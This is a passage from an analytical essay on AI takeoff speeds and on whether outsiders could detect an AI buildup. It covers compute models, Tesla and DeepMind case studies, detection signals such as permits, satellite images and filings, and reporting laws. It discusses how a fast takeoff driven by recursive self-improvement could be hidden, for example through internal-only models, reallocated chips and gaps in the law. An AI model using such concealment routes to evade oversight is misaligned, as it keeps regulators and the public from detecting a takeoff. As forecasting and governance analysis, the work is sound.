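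Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that usefulness can have a threshold. For example, nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb the year before that could destroy a tenth of a city. His favorite case is evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second quadrupling led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Progress may still take everyone by surprise even if it looks smooth afterward, once people know what to plot. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

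Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for skill with technology, so a small change that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for such changes because customers pay for them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire salespeople. Its sales would jump once it hired some, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a modest design change can open up many abilities at once, and that nobody knows whether AI research will find such a change.

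Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same disagreement about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky asked why hardware should keep improving at its usual pace when the researchers were minds running a million times faster than ours. Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that mediocre AI will already have sped up progress.

Christiano seems right that evolution is a poor guide to what a profit-seeking industry will overlook. The historical record is better evidence than analogies of how often technologies have jumped past their earlier trend. Large sums were invested in AI before AGI arrived, as the first two premises require, but this doesn't show that the last step will be gradual. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold, somebody will cross it using data centers that Christiano's investors paid for.

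### From growth rates to a takeoff time

Davidson (2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. This period comes mostly before the one between AGI and superintelligence.

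The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the second AI instead of the first. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a task counts the same as twice as many chips. Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and spending on the run.

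In the simplest version of Davidson's model, people increase effective compute by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson then added complications one at a time.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Constant average growth, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model of human investment, no help from AI | 12 |
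| Same model, with AI automating part of research and the economy | 5 |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary together | 3 |

The drop from twelve years to five comes from AI doing part of the work. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in chip design, software research and the wider economy, which speeds up all three. The final drop comes partly from ruling out impossible combinations. For instance, if AGI is fairly easy to train, the gap to it can't be enormous.

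In the simulations, a tenth of the takeoffs took less than about ten months and a tenth took more than twelve years. According to Davidson, the short takeoffs happen mostly when the gap is small and the largest training run still uses only a small fraction of the world's chips. A developer can then cross most of the gap by moving existing chips onto one run, which takes a great deal of money but doesn't require building anything first. The leading companies have had less room for this since 2023, but at the end of 2025 they still used less than half of the world's AI chips, and their final training runs used only part of that.

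Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. This guess doesn't depend on new data centers, and he said it had not been his main focus.

Three years later, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, rounding down the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. At that rate, crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take four years without any extra help from AI, half as long as in his simplest version. But Epoch AI expects the size of the economy to limit investment growth. Without that growth, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and crossing the gap would take around six years.

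Davidson's model leaves out data and the delay between developing an AI and using it. It also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving current methods rather than by discovering a new kind of learning. Cunningham and colleagues add data as an input, and separate the compute used for training from the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers. A shortage of any one of these inputs could hold back the rest. If AI researchers have a thousand good ideas a day but only enough chips to test ten, more ideas won't help much.

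The newer model also allows for AI getting better at a narrow set of tasks, such as making training code run faster, without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Davidson's model closely ties progress in AI research to progress toward automating everything. If the first can happen without the second, AI research could speed up sharply while AI remains unable to do most cognitive work for years. The newer model also includes conditions under which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips. Those conditions depend on how much AI improves AI research.

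### What could slow the last step

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind first released in June 2026, examines the step from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines ASI more strictly than usual, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Genewein and colleagues consider whether each obstacle that could slow this step would stop progress or only delay it.

Some of the limits are physical. A large training run spends part of its time moving data between memory and processors, and between thousands of chips. As models grow, these transfers can take longer than the arithmetic, so each added chip helps less unless engineers find better ways to connect them. More chips also require more energy, raw materials and sites for data centers. Even if an AI could design a better chip in an afternoon, manufacturing it would still be slow.

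Experiments also take time. AI researchers who think at superhuman speed would still have to wait for training runs to finish, and those runs have tended to get larger. Where research depends on the outside world, its pace is limited by how fast chemical or biological processes run. One of the paper's authors, Alexander Lerchner, argues that AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form new basic concepts of its own without testing them against physical reality, which would tie the growth of intelligence to the pace of ordinary science. This is the most speculative limit in the paper, and the paper notes that large groups of AIs might get past human level even if no single AI could.

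The economic limit depends on which route progress takes. If superintelligence comes mainly from scaling, someone has to keep paying for exponentially more hardware, which is sustainable only while AI earns enough to justify it. If it comes mainly from better algorithms, the cost could be what the paper calls a "marginal friction". The paper doesn't say which route is more likely.

Genewein and colleagues are more confident in answering one common objection, that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers now as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a lot. But if AI can do the research, a company only needs to run more copies of it. They estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many copies within weeks by installing new hardware, or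 within hours by taking chips from other work.

The estimate of weeks assumes that the chips and a powered building are already available. At the largest scale, construction would have to have started about two years earlier. The estimate of hours assumes only that AI research initially used a twentieth or less of the company's chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, so it could not have come close to expanding its research effort 20-fold, because research already had the other half. It could have expanded a small team of automated researchers that much, but they would have competed for chips with their own experiments.

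## Tesla's self-driving program and DeepMind at Google

Industry totals can hide what a buildup looks like at a single company. Journalists, investors and rivals watched Tesla's self-driving program and DeepMind's work inside Google for more than a decade, so the two projects are reasonable tests of how much outsiders could have known at the time and whether that knowledge would have helped them predict what came next.

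### Tesla from Autopilot to the first taxis

Tesla began fitting cars with the hardware for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in October 2014 and turned on automatic steering a year later. Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, while the driver stayed responsible. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry the cameras and computer needed for full self-driving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no such drive had taken place by then.

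Tesla could also collect video clips from customers' cars of situations its software handled badly and train the next version on them, so each car sold added a source of training data without Tesla having to pay another test driver.

In April 2019 Tesla showed investors a chip it had designed for its cars, and Musk forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None were on the road at the end of 2020, but Tesla had given a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that could handle city streets under constant supervision. In 2021 Tesla presented Dojo, a training computer based on another chip it had designed, and in August 2025 it broke up the Dojo team.

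Paid rides began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a Tesla employee in each, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. By that October, the service had large amounts of data and compute behind it. Customers had driven 6 billion miles with supervised FSD, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* reports that Cortex, Tesla's main training cluster, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of the year, but still far more than most companies could obtain.

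On the same call, Musk predicted that by the end of 2025 the service would run without safety drivers in large parts of Austin and reach eight to ten metropolitan areas.

### The driverless service in 2026

Tesla started rides in Austin without an employee in the car on January 22, 2026, three weeks after Musk's deadline. The rest of the forecast took much longer. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) dates those in Miami, Orlando and Tampa to July. At that point Tesla counted seven metropolitan areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car still had a safety driver. By December the driverless service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘's Chinese newspaper report *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Musk had also said in January that he expected regulators in Europe and China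 to approve FSD in February. Nine EU countries had approved it by October, and in December he was still hoping for approval in China.

Tesla's driverless miles grew slowly at first and then very quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by September 3. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports nearly 2 million by the end of September. Tesla announced 10 million on December 2. Kothari found it unclear whether that last figure includes supervised driving, while *特斯拉股东大会* (财闻, 2026) attributes it to Tesla's safety report and calls all of it driverless. These figures fit growth of about 20 percent a week, so 10 million driverless miles is at least believable.

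Spending grew too. Tesla's capital expenditure was about $8.5 billion in 2025 and $13 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This money also pays for car factories and humanoid robots, so it is only a rough measure of what self-driving costs. Research spending in the third quarter was $2.76 billion, 69 percent more than a year earlier. Tesla had more than 205 megawatts of training compute in Texas by July, more than twice as much as at the start of the year, and planned to have 400 by the end of it. It expects volume production of its next car chip, AI5, in the second quarter of 2027, and plans to bring FSD to some customers' cars at about the same time. (Presumably this means FSD without supervision, since customers already have the supervised kind.)

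### What an outsider could learn from Tesla's buildup

Few AI projects have as extensive a public record as Tesla's self-driving program. As a listed company, Tesla must report its spending every quarter. Its cars drive on public streets, and its chief executive often talks about the program publicly.

| When | What outsiders could know | From which record | What they learned only later |
|---|---|---|---|
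| October 2016 | Every new car would have cameras and a self-driving computer | Tesla's announcement | The computer was too weak, and Tesla replaced it in 2019 |
| April 2019 | Tesla was putting its own chip in its cars | Presentation to investors | The chip had a fault, which Musk disclosed in December 2026 |
| October 2025 | 6 billion supervised miles, 81,000 H100-equivalents | Earnings call | Rides without an employee would start in January |
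| July 2026 | 9.7 million cars delivered, over 205 megawatts of training compute | Quarterly update | Driverless miles would grow about 25-fold by December |

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered driverless rides to the public before Tesla did, even though Tesla's buildup of data was more visible. Tesla had far more cars collecting data in 2019, but Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla's first rides without an employee. Waymo had driven only about 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by early 2020. It used more expensive sensors, detailed maps and a great deal of simulation, and it kept to a small area.

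Counting hardware could also mislead people. *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI, reports that Musk told shareholders in December 2026 about a fault in Tesla's 2019 chip. Because of the fault, the chip can read from memory at only an eighth of its successor's rate, instead of the planned rate of about a third. Roughly 4 million cars carry the chip. For years, anyone could have counted those cars correctly and still been much too optimistic in concluding that Tesla had 4 million computers that needed only the right software to drive a car.

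Even professional investors struggled to interpret Tesla's spending. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, reports that Tesla forecast about $20 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, raised this to more than $25 billion in April, and cut it to "in excess of $20 billion" in October. In July, the finance chief had expected spending to keep rising for another two to three years, according to PBS's *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*. After the cut, an investment manager quoted in 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026) asked whether Tesla had only moved the spending to other quarters or whether its robotaxis and robots were running late. Lambert adds that Tesla had booked $3.67 billion of equipment and construction that it had not yet paid for, so real spending was ahead of the reported cash figure. The cut could therefore have looked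 like a slowdown in the buildup when there may not have been one.

The capability was hard to see even after it had arrived. Tesla's cars drove 380,000 unsupervised miles between January and late July, about as many as a dozen busy taxis would. On August 20, seven months after the first rides without an employee, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could still say only that the fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. An AI system doing research inside a company would be harder to check than cars on public streets, which anybody can film.

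### A forecast that people had learned to ignore

Musk could see all of Tesla's internal data, and he still predicted full autonomy for 2017, then for 2020, and then for several later years. His public forecasts are an imperfect test of what insiders could have known, because he was also selling cars and shares, and a cautious engineer at Tesla might have done better. But outsiders couldn't tell which of Tesla's statements reflected the engineering. They could see the numbers of cars, miles and chips rise every year, but that growth was always compatible with driverless cars arriving in one year or in ten.

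This weakens the fourth premise, that a visible buildup warns people in time to act. By October 2025, Musk had said "by the end of the year" so many times that it was reasonable to ignore him. That time he was wrong by three weeks about the first driverless rides, though by many months about the wider service. A long buildup produces many false alarms, and people who have lived through them may not react to the correct one.

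A defender of the argument could reply that the errors were all in the safe direction, since people expected driverless Teslas too early and had nearly a decade to write rules for them. This is a good reply in Tesla's case, because regulators did use some of that time. But it assumes that people keep paying attention to the warning, and it would not help if the next capability came earlier than its builders expected.

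### DeepMind before and after the purchase

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the stated aim of building general artificial intelligence. It attracted little public attention until December 2013, when its researchers described a program that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind had fewer than a hundred employees when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

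DeepMind remained a British company after Google bought it, so it had to file annual accounts at Companies House, the UK's public company register. It lost about £300 million before tax in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Staff costs rose from about £200 million in 2017 to about £400 million in 2018, and by 2020 the company had about a thousand employees. Anyone could see from these accounts that Google was making a large, long-term investment in general AI, although companies have nine months after the end of a year to file them.

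The accounts showed less clearly how much research the money bought. In 2019 Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The next year DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million because its revenue had tripled to £826 million, nearly all of it from other Alphabet companies. The increase in payments within Alphabet turned a large loss into a small profit without any change that mattered to someone watching for AGI.

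They also did not show how many of Google's chips DeepMind was using. In October 2015 its Go program AlphaGo beat a professional player, Fan Hui, in a private match. DeepMind kept the result secret until *Nature* published the research in January 2016. The strongest version described there used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, that March, this time running on chips Google had designed itself. Google did not reveal these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), until May, when it said it had been using them in its data centers for more than a year. Outsiders did not know for at least a year that this hardware existed, although Google was among the most closely watched companies in the world.

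AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed even less. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold's success in an international contest in November 2020, it said it had trained the system for a few weeks on 128 TPU cores, which it compared to 100 to 200 GPUs. Alphabet spent about $22 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and AlphaFold's share was too small to show up in any financial report. Biologists learned how good AlphaFold was at the same time as the public.

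### The merger and the 2026 reshuffle

Until the end of 2022, Alphabet reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", a group of ventures outside its main business. In 2023 it moved them into general corporate costs. That April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the Gemini models. The British company still files accounts, but they cover only part of Google DeepMind. Public information about the lab's separate finances therefore became less complete as the lab became more important. Outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate its compute instead.

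On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stayed on as its chair, became chief scientist of Alphabet, and planned to concentrate on AGI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes a major restructuring after model delays and the departure of several prominent researchers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's technology chief, took over its daily operations and Gemini. According to *DeepMind 重组* (杨, 2026), he reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

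Another change announced the same day is more relevant to a sudden takeoff. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research and will first try to improve its own AI designs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google is supplying money and computing power, but gives no amounts. A small new company working on recursive self-improvement therefore has access to an unknown share of one of the world's largest stocks of chips without having had to build anything.

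| When | What outsiders could know | From which record | What they learned only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google had bought a small lab that wanted to build general AI | Press reports, confirmed by Google | How much compute the lab would get |
| Late 2015 | The lab was growing and working on Go | Research papers, job listings | It had already beaten a professional in October |
| March 2016 | The hardware behind the October win | *Nature* paper | The new version ran on chips that Google had not yet revealed |
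| 2019 | A £470 million loss and a doubling of staff costs in 2018 | Companies House | AlphaFold's accuracy, in November 2020 |
| August 2026 | Google was supplying Discovery Loop with compute | Axios | The amount is still unknown |

### Watching the parent company

For years, outsiders could see Tesla putting cameras into millions of cars and Alphabet spending billions on servers. The third premise is that people outside the project can see it gathering resources. If this means only that outsiders can tell which organizations have the means to build very capable AI, both histories support it.

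DeepMind's history shows that a parent company's resources can be a poor warning sign. In every year since 2014, Alphabet had enough hardware to support a much larger DeepMind, so an observer relying on that sign would have been on alert the whole time. A more specific warning would have required knowing how Alphabet divided its chips among search, advertising, cloud customers and research, which Alphabet did not publish. The Go match against Fan Hui and the use of TPUs against Lee Sedol both stayed secret until Google or DeepMind chose to announce them.

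A superintelligence would be harder to hide in Alphabet's accounts than AlphaGo and AlphaFold were, because those were narrow systems and today's frontier models use a much larger share of their developers' chips. If a developer took half of its chips away from customers for a secret project, services would slow down, clients would complain and word would probably leak. Taking the chips from other research would be much easier to hide, because only employees would notice.

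### Why two famous projects are weak evidence

People use Tesla and DeepMind as examples because they are well known. A sample of well-known projects cannot show how often large projects stay hidden, because it leaves out the hidden ones. Tesla is especially public because it has to report to shareholders and needs customers to believe in the product, while a government laboratory has neither reason to disclose its work.

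Neither case was a takeoff, because neither involved a system speeding up its own development. Driverless taxis do not design better versions of themselves, and AlphaGo did not do DeepMind's research. The two histories are evidence about how visible the years before a result were, but they can't show how much warning would be left once such a speedup began.

Tesla's program was slow partly because cars have to meet rare events on real roads, such as a mattress on the highway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and buying more chips doesn't make these events more frequent. Tesla is a good model for powerful AI if all such AI has to learn this way, but if AI research can get its data from its own computers, Tesla's ten years may be of very little use in estimating how long a takeoff would last.

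### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

Cotra and Narayanan debated this question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI that drives or books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people don't like being test subjects. He thinks AI can learn to handle odd cases without engineers writing a rule for each one, but he expects much of this learning to happen inside organizations doing real work.

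Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if skills learned where data is easy to collect carried over to areas where it is hard to collect. An AI might practice on games, code and simulations until it was very good at learning, and then need only a little experience of the real world. After 10 million attempts at video games, for example, it might need 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of 10 million. She thought AI companies were trying to do this and could well succeed.

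Narayanan agreed that this would count against him. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory, and gave self-driving as his first example. Tesla supports his view, since it needed billions of miles of supervised driving and still took until 2026 to remove its employees from the cars. Waymo fits his view less well. Its engineers had run about 10 billion miles in simulation by 2019, hundreds of times what its cars had driven on public roads, and it launched a driverless service before Tesla did. It still needed those road miles, so it doesn't meet his test, but simulation clearly replaced a lot of driving.

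He also separated the difficulty of collecting data from the harm done by mistakes. A user can throw away a bad report from a research tool, but an agent that buys the wrong plane ticket has spent somebody's money. Driving is worse, because data on rare events is slow to collect and a mistake can kill someone. AI research looks much better on both counts, since a failed experiment only wastes some computer time and the results come back to the same servers that ran it. This is probably the biggest reason not to expect a takeoff to follow Tesla's timetable, although experiments still need chips and time.

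Recent results fit this distinction. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI credited its model Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Unlike self-driving, this work did not require waiting for rare events on the road. Data is easy to get in these fields and mistakes do little harm, so the results show that AI can move fast there, but not whether the ability carries over to messier work, which is what Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about.

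Their disagreement affects how visible a takeoff would be, as well as how fast. If AI has to learn by doing real jobs, its developers must release it early and often, and the public sees weaker versions before stronger ones. Narayanan expected this, and expected the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. Cotra worried that companies would release "minimum viable products" to keep investors interested while putting most of their effort into AI that speeds up AI research. Their later systems could then have abilities that earlier products had not prepared people for. Narayanan thought this unlikely, partly because the companies had already been forced to put more work into products than they wanted.

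Narayanan also objected to acting on a danger that might give no warning. Without something continuous to measure, he said, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra suggested checking AI companies' usage logs and internal productivity experiments for signs that staff are starting to let AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan said such signs would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Both supported rules that would make this information available.

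## What outsiders can see of a buildup, and what can be hidden

Cotra and Narayanan agreed that a company's internal logs would be some of the best evidence of an approaching takeoff. Outsiders don't have those logs, so they must rely on the traces a buildup leaves in public records and at physical sites. Some of these traces appear much earlier than others.

| Signal | What it measures | When outsiders get it |
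|---|---|---|
| Building permits and power contracts | The planned size of a site | Often a year or more before the site opens |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Days to months after the work |
| Chip sales | Total computing power sold | Weeks after the quarter ends |
| Accounts and share filings | Money spent and promised | Up to 45 days after the quarter for a listed US company |
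| Hiring | The skills a company wants | Before the new employee starts |
| Data deals | Data bought from others | At the announcement, or years later in court |
| Legal reports | Large training runs and their risks | Within two weeks in the EU, but only for the regulator |

### Permits and satellite images

Permits are usually the first sign of a new data center that outsiders can see. Data centers need backup power, normally from diesel generators, and in the United States a company needs an air quality permit to run them. The application lists the number and size of the generators and often includes blueprints, so a reader can estimate how much power the finished site will use.

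But companies change their plans. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Some local governments publish no permits online, and xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. National totals are also unreliable. A writer at Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, tried to find out whether American developers were starting more data centers than before and could not get a clear answer.

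Satellite images show what a company has built. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then use product specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so they can work out the site's power from its cooling capacity. They then infer its computing power from the chips its owner was probably buying at the time. At Google's site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

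Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates that a site uses 100 megawatts, the real figure is probably between about 70 and 140. The record power for a single site doubles about every ten months, so a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. The estimates are accurate enough to show which companies have enormous data centers, but too rough to show that one company is a few months ahead.

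Some errors are larger. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious fans outside. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days, so anyone who bought new images twice a year could have missed the whole construction.

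As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. When the project started in late 2025, the database covered about 15 percent, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has trouble finding those under 100 megawatts. Its method also works in countries that disclose less. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

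### Chips and money

Outsiders can count chips as manufacturers sell them, without having to find every data center. Chipmakers rarely publish exact numbers, so estimates of sales rely on financial reports and industry analysts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, so sales figures can come out before the chips are in use.

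Sales figures are much less informative about who has the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner.

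Outsiders can learn a lot about a buildup from financial records, as Anthropic's case shows. As a private company it published no accounts, but some of its suppliers had to. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, SpaceX's share filing in May 2026 disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus sites, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Before Anthropic had published any audited figures, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted more than $180 billion of compute commitments in the company's announcements. An analyst argued in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that supplier and investor records already revealed much about the company's finances.

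More than $100 billion of that money is for Amazon's cloud over ten years, and a large supply of Google chips only starts in 2027, so neither contract reveals much about what Anthropic was running in 2026. Financing can also move a buildup off the company's books. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan for a separate entity to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, in order to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

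Anthropic gave US regulators a confidential draft of its share filing on June 1, almost five months before it filed publicly on October 26. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except electing most of the board. This helps outsiders see who could approve a large change in how the company uses its chips, but not when that change happens. Even a listed company reports only once a quarter, weeks after the quarter ends, so a two-month takeoff could begin and end between two reports.

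### Hiring and data

Job listings show a company's plans early, since it has to advertise before it can hire. But they are hard to interpret, because large AI companies are always hiring power engineers, chip designers and researchers. And if AI systems start doing the research, the company may need fewer new people, so a fall in hiring could mean that the company is struggling or that its AI research is succeeding. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include monitoring where AI researchers work.

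Data purchases sometimes appear in the seller's records. When Reddit went public in 2024, it disclosed data licenses worth $203 million. But a company can get data without such licenses. A court ruling in June 2025 revealed that Anthropic, starting in 2024, had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. A company can also generate data on its own servers, which leaves no contract for outsiders to find.

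### Duties to report large training runs

The law can require companies to tell a regulator what outsiders would otherwise have to guess. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26.

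The EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But the law applies to models that a company puts on the EU market. Its explanatory text excludes a model used only for internal processes, if it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only does AI research, which is the case that matters most for a sudden takeoff.

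California's law requires developers to publish information about a frontier model when they release it, but not to report every training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers unreleased models, but the summaries are confidential and the company writes the assessments itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on compute each quarter. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

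An October 2023 executive order required developers across the United States to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

### What happens inside the building

A photograph of a data center doesn't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the data center has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. Companies often keep their rental contracts secret, and one site can serve several customers and run many jobs at once.

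A regulator with access to a data center's electricity meter could notice when it switches from serving customers to training a model. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites research showing that training and inference produce different patterns of power use over time. The meter would be less helpful if the company switched its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, because both are inference.

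Better algorithms may leave no physical trace. If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, nobody needs to build a data center or sign a power contract. Outsiders used to learn about such methods from research papers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by Noahpinion, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail in 2020, and calls for companies to return to that kind of openness. Foreign spies may know more than the public. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found all the new American data centers exposed to Chinese espionage.

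### Models kept from the public

Several times, companies have had AI that was ahead of anything the public could use. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for many months, so people knew about the ability long before they could try it.

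In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve algorithms. By then, one of its methods for scheduling work had been running in Google's data centers for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. At Google's size, that is comparable to adding a sizable data center, but the gain would not show up in satellite images.

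In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected companies and organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could fix their systems first. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since late February, and the public first learned of the model through a leak in late March. Governments might do the same thing more quietly. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines one possible future in which Beijing starts its own version of Glasswing for powerful Chinese models.

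The delays in these cases ranged from weeks to more than a year. A few weeks is short by the standards of past AI progress, but it could be a large part of a takeoff that lasts only months. Companies chose to disclose these cases or failed to keep them secret, so they can't show how often a model stays hidden.

### How the Manhattan Project stayed secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during World War II, is the standard example of a huge secret program. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built new towns at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and near Hanford, Washington. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today.

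Local people could see a new town going up, but the Army hid its purpose. Managers told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and many of the women who ran the uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making only after Hiroshima. The Army put the money under vague headings in the military budget, and most members of Congress voted for it without knowing what it was for. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about Hanford in 1943, the secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and he agreed. That June the government's censorship office asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. Even so, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk.

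Some specialists detected the secret Allied work on an atomic bomb. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was checking foreign journals for reactions to his own work on nuclear fission when he noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working in secret and wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain, and later had several sources inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Germany also had leading nuclear physicists, but some of those held in England at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

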